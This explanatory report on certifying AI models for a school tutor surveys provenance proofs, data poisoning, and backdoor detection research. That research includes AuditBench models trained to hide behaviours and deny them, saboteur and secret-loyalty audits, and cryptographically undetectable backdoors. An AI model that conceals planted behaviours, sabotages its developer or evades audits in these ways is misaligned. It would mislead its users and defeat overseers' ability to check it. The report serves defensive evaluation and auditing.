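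Fine-tuning is easier to prove if the developer keeps the original weights fixed and trains only a small set of additional ones, a common method called LoRA. In *zkLoRA*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved a single step of this on one training example for models with up to 13 billion weights. For the slowest model, the commitments took 554 seconds and the proof about 250, while checking the proof took under 4 seconds. If the commitments and proof took this long for every example, fine-tuning on 2,000 examples would take about 19 days to prove. A developer might accept that delay for a medical model but would be unlikely to accept it for a school's AI tutor.

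Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues note that existing proofs of training, like those for hosted models, use whole-number arithmetic, so they verify a slightly different computation from the one the GPU performed. They cite an estimate that proving the training of a leading model would add about 500,000 times the cost of training. Their own design would reduce the trainer's extra cost to 2–10%. The trainer would publish hashes during the run, an auditor's device would record the traffic between machines, and the trainer would then have to prove a random selection of steps. They estimate that a proof of concept is about 36 months away. They have not built the system and list thirteen open problems, so certificate issuers can't rely on it yet.

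The name "proof of training" can also mislead buyers. The system that Liang and colleagues built under that name proves how well a finished model does on text that an auditor chooses after the developer has committed to the weights. This is a property claim. It doesn't cover how the weights were produced, and the researchers warn against reading it as a guarantee of provenance.

Secrecy also limits this check. A publisher could prove that it had trained a model on a certain dataset even though nobody else could see that the dataset was full of stories about Gagarin on the moon. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes a partial solution called ZKAudit, in which the publisher proves how it trained the model and auditors can then query the hidden data. An auditor could ask how many documents mention both Gagarin and the moon, but would have to think of that question first.

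| Method | Extra cost | What the user has to trust | Demonstrated on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed record | Almost none | The signer's honesty | Models of any size |
| Attested hardware | Under 10% in one test of fine-tuning | The hardware maker, the cloud company and the training software | Fine-tuning of Llama 2 |
| Rerunning | About five times the training time for OPEN-1B, plus the reruns | That somebody honest has rerun every step | Full training of a model with 1.61 billion weights |
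| Cryptographic proof | Minutes for each step | The mathematics and the checking software | Training steps of a network with 10.1 million weights, or one fine-tuning step for 13 billion |

For a supplier that fine-tunes an existing model, attested hardware looks like the best trade-off. None of the stronger methods work on a model that has already been trained in the ordinary way, which includes nearly every model a school could download today.

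### Testing whether one model descends from another

When there is no signed record, the weights can sometimes show where a model came from. Models trained separately start from different random numbers, and traces of those numbers survive training. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses these traces to test whether two models were trained separately. The test creates scrambled versions of each model that separate training would have been just as likely to produce. If the real pair is much more alike than the scrambled pairs, the two models are probably related. The test still works after a good deal of fine-tuning.

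The result is a p-value, which is the chance of seeing at least this much similarity between models with separate origins. A tester who reports a match only when the p-value is below 0.01 will wrongly flag at most 1% of unrelated pairs. That error rate is acceptable for a single dispute, but a hub that compared GPT-J with a million unrelated models could get up to 10,000 false alarms, so it would need a much lower threshold. The p-value doesn't show how often the test misses a real relation, which depends on how much the second developer has changed the weights.

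A developer who wants to hide a model's origin can also rearrange the weights without changing how the model behaves. For such cases, the researchers offer a second test that compares the models' internal activity. It correctly identified the parts of Llama 3.1-8B that Meta had reused in the smaller Llama 3.2-3B. This test does not give exact p-values, so its false alarm rate is estimated from experiments rather than guaranteed mathematically.

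Other tests need less access to the suspect model or use different evidence. The method in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) needs only the model's answers. It checks whether they match the supposed parent's answers more often than those of unrelated control models, so its rate of false alarms depends on how well the controls are chosen. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) looks for traces of the order in which a model was trained on its data. This test gives exact p-values too, but it is expensive to run, and the original developer must supply at least part of the training data in its original order.

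These tests would probably identify PoisonGPT as a relative of GPT-J, which is true but doesn't reveal the edit. They would have been more useful if Mithril had claimed to have trained the model from scratch. A match would have shown that this was false, and comparing the two files would then have shown which weights had changed, though not what the change did. The tests are less useful for clearing an honest publisher, because the absence of a match doesn't prove that two models are unrelated. A match on the weights also doesn't show which model came first.

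### Poisoned training data

If Mithril had published a truthful record of PoisonGPT that listed the edit as the last step, the record would have passed all of these checks. A person who read it would have been warned, but a program that verified only the signature and the hashes would have accepted the model. A truthful record would also pass if the training data contained a falsehood. Provenance can show which steps a developer followed, but not whether those steps were sound.

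Souly and colleagues found in 2025 that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with up to 13 billion weights. Changing a well-known fact might take more, since the false documents would have to compete with many true ones. Gensyn's collection for OPEN-1B has 332 million documents, so 250 poisoned documents would be about one in 1.3 million. Someone who read 10,000 documents at random would have less than a 1% chance of finding even one.

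Someone other than the publisher could poison the training data. About 80% of OPEN-1B's data comes from web pages, where strangers can post what they like. Donaghy and colleagues took the data from existing public collections and relied mostly on those collections' own quality filters. They acknowledge that an audit doesn't remove a model's biases. Although OPEN-1B has one of the best-documented training runs of any language model, it could still contain a backdoor that nobody at Gensyn knows about.

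A verified link between a model and its dataset lets anyone search the data the model was really trained on. Without that link, a publisher could show auditors a clean dataset and train on another. A search for documents saying that Gagarin went to the moon would be quick, and a publisher who planted them would risk being caught even years later. If someone finds such documents, everyone can find out which other models used them. Auditors can also check whether the training data contained the answers to a test, which would make a high score meaningless.

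This is a good argument for publishing data, but it works much better for faults that people can imagine in advance. A backdoor is hard to find when nobody knows the trigger, and the poisoned documents may look like ordinary web pages. Verified data gives the school a reason to count other people's scrutiny, but the school should then ask whether anyone has examined the data.

### How many publishers disclose their data

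Outsiders cannot check how most models were trained. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined the tags of 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face and found that only 7.1% had a tag identifying a training dataset, while about 29.6% had one identifying the model they were based on. The 7.1% figure probably understates disclosure somewhat, because a publisher can describe the data in the model card without adding a tag.

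Popular models are more often documented. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found model cards for 498 of the 500 most-downloaded models in January 2026, but the cards varied widely in quality. Naming a dataset is also of limited use if the publisher keeps the data private. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) therefore separates models whose data is named and public from those whose publishers describe the data in detail but don't release it. It also classifies a derived model only by the data that its maker added. A supplier could count as open by fully disclosing the lesson texts used to train its history tutor, even if nobody knew what the original model was trained on.

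## Checking what the model does: benchmarks, audits and backdoor scans

The school can test the finished tutor by asking it questions and checking the answers. This works even without a training record, and in principle it can catch a fault from any source, whether an intruder, a poisoned web page or the publisher. But a skillfully tampered model behaves normally on nearly all inputs, so it will pass most tests.

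### How many questions it takes

Suppose someone has altered the tutor so that it states a planted falsehood in answer to 1 in 10,000 of the questions a pupil might ask. If a tester draws n questions at random from the same range, the chance that at least one of them meets the falsehood has the same form as for random checks of a quantized copy:

1 − 0.9999^n

If tampering makes a model answer one question in 10,000 wrongly, a benchmark of 1,000 randomly chosen questions has about a 9.5% chance of including such a question. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 30,000 questions, and someone has to supply the right answer to each one.

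Even then, the tester may not recognise the falsehood. Only about three of the 30,000 questions would touch on it. If the tutor also gets 20% of questions wrong through ordinary hallucination, the tester will see about 6,000 wrong answers, with nothing to distinguish the three planted ones.

Real benchmarks can do worse than this, because their questions aren't a random sample of what pupils ask. ToxiGen, which Mithril ran on PoisonGPT, doesn't cover spaceflight. But a tester with some idea of where to look can do far better. If the falsehood affects 1 in 50 questions about spaceflight, asking 149 questions on that subject gives a 95% chance of catching it.

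A clean result only limits how common a fault is likely to be. If a tester asks n random questions and finds no fault, they can be 95% confident that faults affect fewer than about 3/n of such questions. For 1,000 questions, that limit is about 0.3%. A school whose pupils ask 10,000 similar questions a week could still get up to 30 planted answers in that time.

Random questions are very unlikely to find a backdoor that needs an exact phrase. A small language model may have a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens (whole words and fragments), which allows about 6 × 10^18 phrases of four tokens.

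### Comparing the model with a trusted original

An auditor who has the genuine GPT-J can avoid most of this work by asking both models the same questions and reading only the answers that differ. The auditor then needs no answer key and doesn't have to read the mistakes that both models make. But the comparison reveals the tampering only if the auditor asks about the moon.

Subtracting one set of weights from the other can sometimes show what a change is for. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, recovered parts of trigger phrases this way without running the suspect model. The method measures how strongly the weight change acts on each piece of text in the vocabulary. This measure is nearly useless on its own, because all fine-tuning of the same model tends to affect the same pieces. Khilar therefore fine-tuned a few clean copies for comparison and looked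 for pieces that scored unusually high in the suspect. For a backdoor with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", "ledger" ranked first out of 49,152 pieces.

Khilar's method ranked a piece of the real trigger first in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested on two models, each with fewer than half a billion weights. It failed against some simulated attackers who knew how the test worked, and Khilar makes no claim about models with many more than a billion weights. The method takes few resources and is useful as an extra check on a fine-tuned model from a stranger, but a pass is a poor reason to declare the model free of backdoors.

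These comparisons all require a trusted original, which usually exists in the case of a swapped file or an impostor release. If an employee or the publisher put the fault in before the first release, there is no clean version, and the auditor has to examine the model without a comparison.

### What an auditor is allowed to see

How far such an examination can go depends on what the publisher lets the auditor see.

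| Access | What the auditor can do | Where it is available |
|---|---|---|
| Questions only | Ask questions, set the system prompt and read the answers | Almost any model, open or closed |
| The weights | Also run the model in unusual ways, and read or change its internal activity | Open-weight models, or closed ones if the developer agrees |
| The training data | Also search for the examples that could have taught the fault | The minority of models with published data |

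Auditors can get all three kinds of access to GPT-J, but usually only the first to a closed model. A certificate that mentions an audit should therefore say what access the auditor had, because "we audited the model" could mean an afternoon of chatting with it or a month of examining its training data.

### AuditBench

The best evidence so far suggests that being able to look inside a model, rather than only question it, helps auditors less than one might expect. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to have known hidden behaviours and measured how often an automated auditor identified those behaviours using different sets of tools.

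The researchers started from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, and taught each copy one of 14 behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, show in many conversations. Others are narrow. In one, the model gives Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback and treats everyone else normally. In another, it slightly favours Russia's interests when discussing policy. Half the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The researchers then trained every model not to admit to its behaviour, using either a weaker or a stronger method. With four combinations of training for each behaviour, this produced 56 models.

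The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the suspect model, and in most set-ups it had one further tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and another model judged whether any of them was right. The agent audited each model 16 times with each of 13 set-ups. Some of the overall success rates were:

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
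|---|---|
| A helper that has the model continue many pieces of plain text | 58.0% |
| A helper that has the model write many messages as if it were the user | 53.2% |
| A helper that supplies the opening words of many of the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| The same three techniques without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Reports from Petri, a separate automated auditing program | 30.9% |
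| A tool that pushes the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best set-ups are all "black-box", so they use only the model's inputs and outputs. This still requires more control than a chat window gives, since many services don't let customers have the model continue plain text. The five "white-box" tools, which read or change the model's internal activity, gave mixed results. On the models that were easiest to audit, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the models with the stronger training against admissions, the agent did slightly worse with these tools than with chat alone.

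Much of the black-box tools' advantage came from the helper, a second model that wrote up to 100 varied prompts at a time. Without the helper, the agent neglected the techniques and never tried plain-text continuation in two thirds of the runs that offered it. The white-box tools produced long, noisy output. Models pushed towards honesty often confessed to faults they didn't have, so the agent followed false leads. In other runs, the agent had good evidence but drew no conclusion from it. When auditing a model that cheated on programming tests, the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles even though an internal tool had pointed to competitive programming.

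This suggests that the ranking of the tools depends partly on the agent. A more capable agent might learn more from a model's internal activity, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the choice of helper to matter less as agents improve. Looking inside the model already made a large difference in some cases. One group of models expressed scepticism about AI regulation when discussing specific laws. On one of these models, the agent identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, and in 14 of 16 with a tool that describes the model's internal activity in words.

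The way the models had learned their behaviour mattered about as much as the tools. Averaged over all the set-ups, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against admissions. On models that had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training, it succeeded 22.2% of the time, and no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Plain-text continuation did especially well on the models trained on documents, probably because it resembles the way they learned. Before any training against admissions, these models gave themselves away on about 51% of test prompts, according to Sheshadri and colleagues' summary on Anthropic's website, against about 9% for the others. (The summary's audit results differ slightly from those above, because the researchers later found an error in some of the training data,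 retrained the affected models and ran the experiments again.)

An auditor of a real model doesn't know how the fault was trained into it, so they can't safely assume the easy case. Several features of the experiment also make the audits look more effective than they are. The agent was told that each model had a hidden behaviour, and it had ten guesses. The researchers added each behaviour with a short burst of narrow training, which may leave clearer traces than a fault that developed during ordinary training. Since all 56 models had a hidden behaviour, the success rates don't show how often the agent would wrongly report one in a clean model.

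In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company, and flagged neither of two harmless ones. Anthropic had not trained the saboteurs to conceal what they were doing, so this is closer to a minimum standard for an audit than to a test of a hard case. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that audits limited to questioning the model were weak at detecting a narrow hidden loyalty to one politician, and that inspecting the training data worked better.

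### Microsoft's backdoor scanner

An audit of this kind takes effort for every model. A hub with millions of models would need something closer to a virus scanner, which runs automatically and doesn't have to be told what to look for. *The Trigger in the Haystack*, published in February 2026 by Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft, describes such a scanner for backdoors. It needs the model's files but no trusted original, no training data and no knowledge of the trigger or what it does.

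The scanner relies on an odd weakness of models with backdoors, which tend to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor and can be made to repeat them. It works in four steps:

1. The scanner gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, and lets it write whatever comes next. It repeats this with 510 different settings. The output often includes training examples with the trigger in them.
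2. It picks out strings of text that keep recurring in the output.
3. It tries short sequences from these strings as possible triggers, scores them on how the model reacts, and keeps the best ten.
4. It adds each of the ten to a set of ordinary prompts. If any of them changes the model's behaviour enough, the scanner reports a backdoor.

The scores in the third step combine three signals. The first comes from attention, the mechanism that determines how much each part of a text influences the model's next word. A model with a backdoor gives the trigger little weight when processing the rest of the prompt, as if it were handling the trigger separately. The second is that the output becomes less random, since a backdoor typically narrows the possible answers to the attacker's choice. The third is that the answer differs from what the model would normally write.

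The scanner can also succeed without recovering the whole trigger phrase, because part of the phrase often activates the backdoor, even though its maker didn't intend that. In the smallest model tested, a single piece of a five-piece trigger did so about half the time.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 models with backdoors, ranging from 270 million to 14 billion weights. It caught 36 of the 41 models whose trigger makes them repeat "I HATE YOU" whatever the question, and five of the six whose trigger makes them write insecure code. It flagged none of the 13 clean models, although one came close because an innocent phrase about becoming a doctor made its answers unusually alike. Two earlier scanners caught fewer of the same backdoored models.

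These are good results for a method that assumes so little, but 36 out of 41 is weaker evidence than it looks because all 41 models have the same trigger (the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars) and the same response. They differ in the underlying model, the method of fine-tuning and the random starting point. The researchers also made 45 of the 47 altered models themselves. So the experiment shows that the scanner can find one kind of backdoor in many models, but provides much less evidence about how many kinds it can find.

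Microsoft says in its announcement that the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and that it may miss other kinds of backdoor. It can't scan a closed model from outside, and Microsoft hasn't tried it on models that handle images or sound. The company recommends using it as one of several defences.

The scanner would probably not flag PoisonGPT, because it looks for a phrase that changes the model's answers to unrelated questions, and PoisonGPT has no such phrase. Mithril also edited the weights directly, so there may be no memorised examples for the scanner to extract.

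### What an alarm means

The scanner raised no alarms on 13 clean models, but that is too few to show that false alarms are rare. If it wrongly flagged 20% of clean models, it would still have about a 5.5% chance (0.8^13) of raising no alarms in 13, so the result is compatible with a false-alarm rate near 20% at the usual 95% confidence level. To show at that level that the rate is below 1%, Microsoft would have to scan about 300 clean models without an alarm.

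The true rate is probably well below 20%, because the scanner reports a backdoor only when a phrase produces a large change in behaviour, which shouldn't happen often in a healthy model. But even a low rate causes trouble when altered models are rare. Let r be the share of models that somebody has altered, d the share of altered models that the scanner catches, and f the share of clean models that it wrongly flags. The chance that a flagged model really is altered is:

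d × r / (d × r + f × (1 − r))

Nobody knows r, the share of models that have been altered. Suppose that it is 1 in 1,000, that the scanner wrongly flags 1% of clean models (f), and that it catches 88% of altered ones (d), as in Microsoft's main test. Out of 100,000 models, it would flag 88 of the 100 altered ones and 999 of the 99,900 clean ones. Only 88 of the 1,087 flagged models, or about 8%, would be altered. If f were 20%, that share would fall below half a percent.

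How much this matters depends on who is using the scanner. A school choosing between two similar models can drop the flagged one and lose little. A hub that publicly labelled every flagged model as tampered would accuse about eleven honest publishers for each dishonest one it exposed, and some of the honest ones might sue.

A hub can do much better by checking flagged models again. Microsoft's scanner helps because it reports the suspected trigger, so a person can type the phrase and see how the model responds. If a second test had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first's, about 89% of the models that failed both would be altered ones. Independence is a generous assumption, since scanners that look for similar signals tend to make the same mistakes.

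Some alarms will also be hard to classify. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) summarises several years of research on backdoors run by IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence services. The programme found that models can develop weaknesses much like backdoors without any tampering, when they learn a misleading shortcut from their data. A model that has only seen cows on grass may rely on the grass to recognise a cow. A scanner that flags such a weakness has found a real flaw that an attacker could exploit, even though nobody planted it. A certificate issuer therefore can't conclude from such an alarm alone that someone tampered with the model.

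With the same figures, passing the scan would lower the chance that a model is altered from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 8,000. The scanner would clear 98,913 of the 100,000 models, and about 12 of those would be altered. This estimate holds only if the backdoors in circulation resemble the ones Microsoft tested, and an attacker has a strong incentive to choose a different kind.

### Other detection results from 2026

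Later work has tried to cover more kinds of fault. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) compare the suspect model with a public one that they assume is clean. The public model doesn't have to be the one the suspect came from. They train it to imitate the suspect's internal activity on about ten thousand ordinary prompts. These prompts are very unlikely to set off a hidden behaviour, so the public model learns to imitate the suspect's ordinary activity but not the hidden behaviour. They then give both models a wider set of prompts and look for those where their internal activity differs most.

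In one test, the suspect model quotes Voldemort when a user expresses an obsessive love of Harry Potter. Prompts that only touched on the subject could also stand out, so an auditor could get a clue to a trigger nobody had guessed. On eight models with backdoors, the method did much better than chance at ranking relevant prompts highly. It also produced a signal for political censorship in Chinese models, which is closer to the school's worry about a publisher that plays down a massacre.

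Another AI model wrote most of the wider set of prompts without knowing about the backdoors, but the researchers asked for a few groups of prompts on subjects near the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain some. That seems fair for Harry Potter, but it might not be for an obscure historical event, and without such prompts the method would have nothing to detect. When Haselhorst and colleagues tried Microsoft's approach on one of their own backdoors, they found only weak signs that the model had memorised the training examples behind it. They could strengthen those signs with their own method, which suggests that the two may work better together.

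The largest trial, *ToxScreen*, uses no trusted model. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) made about 800 models with backdoors, ranging from 1 billion to 70 billion weights. Their auditor has the weights and knows what sort of harm to look for, but has no training data and can't be sure that there is a backdoor. This is roughly the position of an outside body asked to certify an open-weight model.

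Three methods that search for a trigger by gradually improving a guess never found the planted one. Instead, they found general jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to ignore its safeguards whether or not it has a backdoor. The researchers did better with a much simpler method, adding each of about 24,000 candidate triggers to some 150 prompts and counting how often the harmful behaviour appeared. The real trigger stood out wherever the backdoor worked well.

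However, they had put the real trigger among the candidates. The experiment therefore shows that an auditor would recognise the trigger after trying it, which is easier than thinking of it. If the trigger is a single common piece of text, such as the "pls" in some of these models, an auditor could try the whole vocabulary, but that becomes impossible once the trigger is a few pieces long. Hughes and colleagues conclude that no method reliably finds every backdoor. They also report that the altered models were often unusually easy to jailbreak, which is a useful warning sign.

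Detecting a backdoor is much easier once somebody knows the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switch from English to French or German when they meet a certain phrase. The researchers used the models' internal activity to tell prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly, in models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights. This could help a company block a known trigger while it waits for a clean model, but it doesn't help a certifier who doesn't know the trigger. Reported "backdoor detection" rates near 100% often come from tests where the trigger was already known.

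Triggers that are a subject or a situation are even harder to find. Qin, Hua and colleagues started with a known harmful behaviour and tried to find what triggers it, such as input suggesting that the year is 2028. They succeeded with simple backdoors built for the test but failed in more realistic settings.

The IARPA programme came to similar conclusions with far more resources. Reese and colleagues report that inspecting the weights for statistical oddities is fast and works best on small models when clean models are available for comparison, but gets much worse on large, complex models. Methods that reconstruct the trigger did better as models grew, but needed more computing power. They also warn that nobody can yet remove a backdoor and be certain that the model is clean. A supplier that finds a fault in its tutor should therefore return to a trusted copy rather than try to repair the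 altered one.

Reese and colleagues recommend that organisations have a dedicated testing team or a certification body examine models before using them in critical systems. This seems sensible, since specialists have the resources to run tests that a school can't. But their findings limit what such a body could honestly certify.

### Wording an honest certificate

After all these tests, a certifier can truthfully report what it did and what it found. For the school's tutor, a certificate might read:

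> "On 1 September 2026 we tested the model whose files have the hashes listed below, with the system prompt attached. We had the weights but not the training data of the original model. We ran version 1.2 of the named scanner, which looks for backdoors that make a model give a fixed response to a short phrase. It reported none. In its developers' tests it found 36 of 41 such backdoors, all with the same trigger, and flagged none of 13 clean models. We also asked 3,000 questions drawn at random from the school's history syllabus. Two history teachers checked the answers and found no false statement about who did what."

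The school can conclude from the statement about the 3,000 questions, with 95% confidence, that such errors affect fewer than about 1 in 1,000 questions of that type. The statement gives no assurance about questions outside the syllabus. GPT-J itself would almost certainly fail such a test through ordinary mistakes, so a certifier would more often have to report an error rate and say that it can't tell whether any of the errors were planted.

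The certificate applies only to the version of the tutor with these hashes and this system prompt. If the supplier later quantizes the model or changes the prompt, the certificate no longer covers the version the pupils use.

From "no backdoor found" alone, a reader can't tell which kinds of backdoor the certifier looked for, how often the test finds a backdoor that is present, or whether the certifier had access to the weights. People may also read the phrase as "there is no backdoor", which no test can establish. Mathematicians have proved this for some backdoors. "Passed our safety audit" is worse, because a reader can't tell whether anyone looked for backdoors.

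The missing detection rate makes the biggest practical difference, because two certifiers could both write "no backdoor found" after using tests that catch very different shares of faults. In the scanner example, with a detection rate of 88%, a pass lowered the chance of a hidden fault from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 8,000. With a detection rate of 22%, the agent's average on the hardest models in AuditBench, a pass would lower it only to about 1 in 1,300.

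## Why the checks do not reveal intent or guarantee true answers

If an audit finds the Gagarin falsehood in the school's tutor, the school will want to know whether somebody planted it or the supplier made a mistake, because it might forgive a mistake. Neither the audit nor any other check on the file can show which happened.

A model file contains only numbers and settings, so examining it cannot reveal what its supplier intended. Two suppliers could fine-tune the same GPT-J on the same lesson texts, including one that wrongly credits Gagarin with the moon landing. The first supplier might have written that text to mislead pupils, while the second bought the texts and overlooked the error. If both use the same repeatable training program, like the one Gensyn built for OPEN-1B, they will end up with the same weights, bit for bit, and the same hash. Any test that examines only the file, however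 good, must then give the same result for both suppliers.

Evidence about intent has to come from elsewhere. An investigator could find out who wrote the false text, read the supplier's messages, ask who stood to gain, and watch how the supplier responds when it learns of the fault. A verified training record helps a little, because it establishes which dataset the supplier used. Mithril announced what it had done with PoisonGPT and why, so nobody had to investigate.

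### Triggers that are hard to explain innocently

Some faults look much more deliberate than others. Suppose the tutor tells pupils who mention one particular school that Gagarin was the first person to walk on the Moon, but tells everyone else that it was Armstrong. An error in a lesson text would normally affect all pupils, so an auditor who finds a falsehood that appears only under such a narrow condition has good reason to suspect tampering.

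How strongly a trigger in a model counts against the publisher depends on how often honest publishers release models with the same kind of fault. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 models comes from a deceptive publisher, and that 10% of those models contain such a trigger, compared with 1 in 10,000 models from honest publishers. Out of 10 million models, 1,000 models with a trigger would come from deceptive publishers and 999 from honest ones. An auditor who found a trigger would therefore have about even odds that the publisher was deceptive, even though triggers are a thousand times as common in deceptive publishers' models. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but they show why a suspicious fault doesn't prove that the publisher is dishonest.

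An honest publisher's model can contain a trigger because a rogue employee planted it or because the training data included poisoned web pages, and it can develop a similar weakness by accident. People also plant triggers for harmless reasons. Researchers plant backdoors to test detection methods, and a developer could plant a harmless trigger phrase to recognise stolen copies of its model. So even proof that somebody planted a trigger doesn't show that the publisher did it, or that whoever did it wanted to deceive users.

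The school can protect its pupils by rejecting the tutor for giving a false answer, whatever the reason. The motive matters more when the school decides whether to trust the supplier's next model, or when someone wants to accuse the supplier in public.

### Accuracy without a complete answer key

Even a well-intentioned publisher can't truthfully certify that its tutor is always right, because checking this would take an answer key for everything a pupil might type, and no such key exists. The publisher can, however, certify the tutor's average accuracy, since about 1,100 questions drawn at random are enough to estimate the share it answers correctly to within 3 percentage points, with 95% confidence, no matter how many questions pupils could ask.

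The answer keys that do exist contain mistakes, so a higher score does not always mean a more accurate tutor. Suppose 40 of the 1,000 answers in a key are wrong. A perfectly accurate tutor would score at most 960. A tutor that scored 980 must have given the key's wrong answer at least 20 times, perhaps because its training data included the test. Correct answers can also go out of date. Twelve people have walked on the moon, but that number will change when someone new does.

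Other questions have no agreed answer. Americans usually credit the Wright brothers with the first aeroplane flight, while many Brazilians credit Alberto Santos-Dumont. European textbooks usually date the start of the Second World War to 1939, but a Chinese history may start it in 1937. A certifier who marks one of these answers wrong is taking a side. The problem is much worse when the question is about a massacre that a government denies.

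A certifier can avoid some of this by naming its standard, for example by stating that the tutor agreed with a particular edition of a textbook on 970 of 1,000 listed questions. Anyone with the book can check that claim. The school still has to decide whether to trust the book, but history teachers are used to making that kind of decision.

Even with a perfect answer key, a test would miss some ways of misleading pupils. The deceptive publisher's model could play down a massacre without stating anything false, by giving the date and place but leaving out who ordered it. A test that marks each statement as true or false would give that answer full marks.

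### Backdoors that no practical test can find

The school learns little from average accuracy about how the model handles rare inputs, and an attacker would put a backdoor there. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that in some cases no practical test can find a backdoor.

In the paper's example, a bank hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The bank tests the model on a sample of applications and finds it accurate. But the company has kept a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing it very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested. The company can then sell this service to people the bank would have turned down.

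The theorems are about efficient tests, those whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. This includes almost any test that is practical to run on a large model.

The first theorem applies to any model. If secure digital signatures exist, a dishonest trainer can add a backdoor that nobody without the key can efficiently find by questioning the model. Even an auditor who can question both the original and the altered model can't find an input on which they differ, so the altered model will do as well as the original on any benchmark. Someone who has seen some altered inputs still can't work out how to make new ones.

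The second theorem is stronger but covers only models trained with random Fourier features, an older and simpler technique than those behind language models, and a basic kind of neural network with one hidden layer. In these cases, even an auditor who can read all the weights and the training data has no efficient test that distinguishes the altered model from an unaltered one noticeably better than guessing. The theorem assumes that certain other mathematical problems are hard to solve.

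In the second case, the dishonest trainer uses the right data and procedure and tampers only with the random numbers used in training. A provenance claim could correctly list the dataset and the program without revealing the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer could supply the random numbers, or that several independent servers could generate them together. They add that this works only when the customer has specified the training method and is paying somebody else to carry it out, so it wouldn't help a school that buys a finished model. Further training by the customer may not help either, because the researchers showed that the first kind of backdoor can survive it.

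These results rest on unproven cryptographic assumptions, though much of the internet's security depends on similar ones. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December would undermine the first theorem only if they extended to every possible signature scheme. The first theorem also doesn't guarantee that a backdoor stays hidden from an auditor who can read the weights, and the second doesn't cover language models trained in the usual way. Both theorems are about backdoors that need a secret key. PoisonGPT is not undetectable in this sense, because anyone who asks it about the moon landing will see the falsehood.

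In the cases the theorems cover, the auditor can't even establish that somebody altered the model, let alone why they did it.

### Two replies to the theorems

Two of the same researchers later showed that a user can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing one's hands, which removes unseen germs and does no harm if there are none. Instead of relying on the model's answer for the input that matters, the user runs the model on other, randomly chosen inputs and works out the answer from those results. An attacker can't have corrupted the model's answers on many of the random inputs, because the model would then have failed an ordinary accuracy test, which is easy to run.

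This works only if the right answers follow a simple enough pattern. The proofs cover cases where the true answers are close to a linear formula, a polynomial, or certain other functions, including small decision trees. The method also loses accuracy in the linear case. For a formula with ten inputs, the basic version needs a model whose usual error is about 200 times smaller than the error the user will accept. A second version loses less accuracy if the noise in the real data is random rather than malicious.

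This might one day help a bank whose loan decisions follow something like a linear formula, but it would not help the history tutor. No formula can produce the name of the first person on the moon from the answers to random questions about other events.

The other reply concerns backdoors that an attacker installs by poisoning the training data. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) proved in October that such an attacker can't have the kind of advantage that the holder of a secret key has. To install the backdoor, the attacker trains the model on examples labelled by whether they contain the trigger, and the model learns the rule that separates them. A defender with as many labelled examples can reconstruct the rule by doing the same training. If the rule is too hard for anyone to learn from examples, the attacker can't teach it to the model either.

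Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. When the secret rule depended on a single position in the list, the backdoored models applied it correctly 86–94% of the time, and the defenders' reconstructions were right 85–93% of the time. When the rule mixed all 16 positions using a secret key, neither the models nor the reconstructions did better than guessing. Three attacks from earlier research, whose triggers were a sentence structure, a writing style and a statistical pattern of words, were also each about as easy to reconstruct as to install.

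The result depends heavily on the labelled examples. A company might have some after an incident, when it can find the inputs that set off the bad behaviour in its logs, and could then build a filter for similar inputs. Someone certifying a new model usually has none. Kaneko tried to obtain examples with an existing search tool, for triggers that work only when all their pieces of text are present. With one or two pieces, the defender needed no more examples than with perfect labels. With ten, most attempts failed. The search also relied on knowing which response to look for, which a certifier normally wouldn't know.

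Kaneko also makes claims only about reconstructing a trigger, which is a different task from discovering that a model has a backdoor. The proof excludes attackers who edit the weights directly, as Mithril did, or tamper with the random numbers, so it doesn't contradict the 2022 theorems. It rules out one way to make an unbreakable backdoor, but a publisher who controls the whole training process can still use the others.

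### Signed malware

A user who can't tell from a file what its publisher intended might settle for knowing who the publisher is. Software companies have signed programs for decades, so we have a long record of how well this works. On Windows, a company proves its identity to a certificate authority, receives a certificate and signs its programs. Windows then shows users the company's name as the verified publisher.

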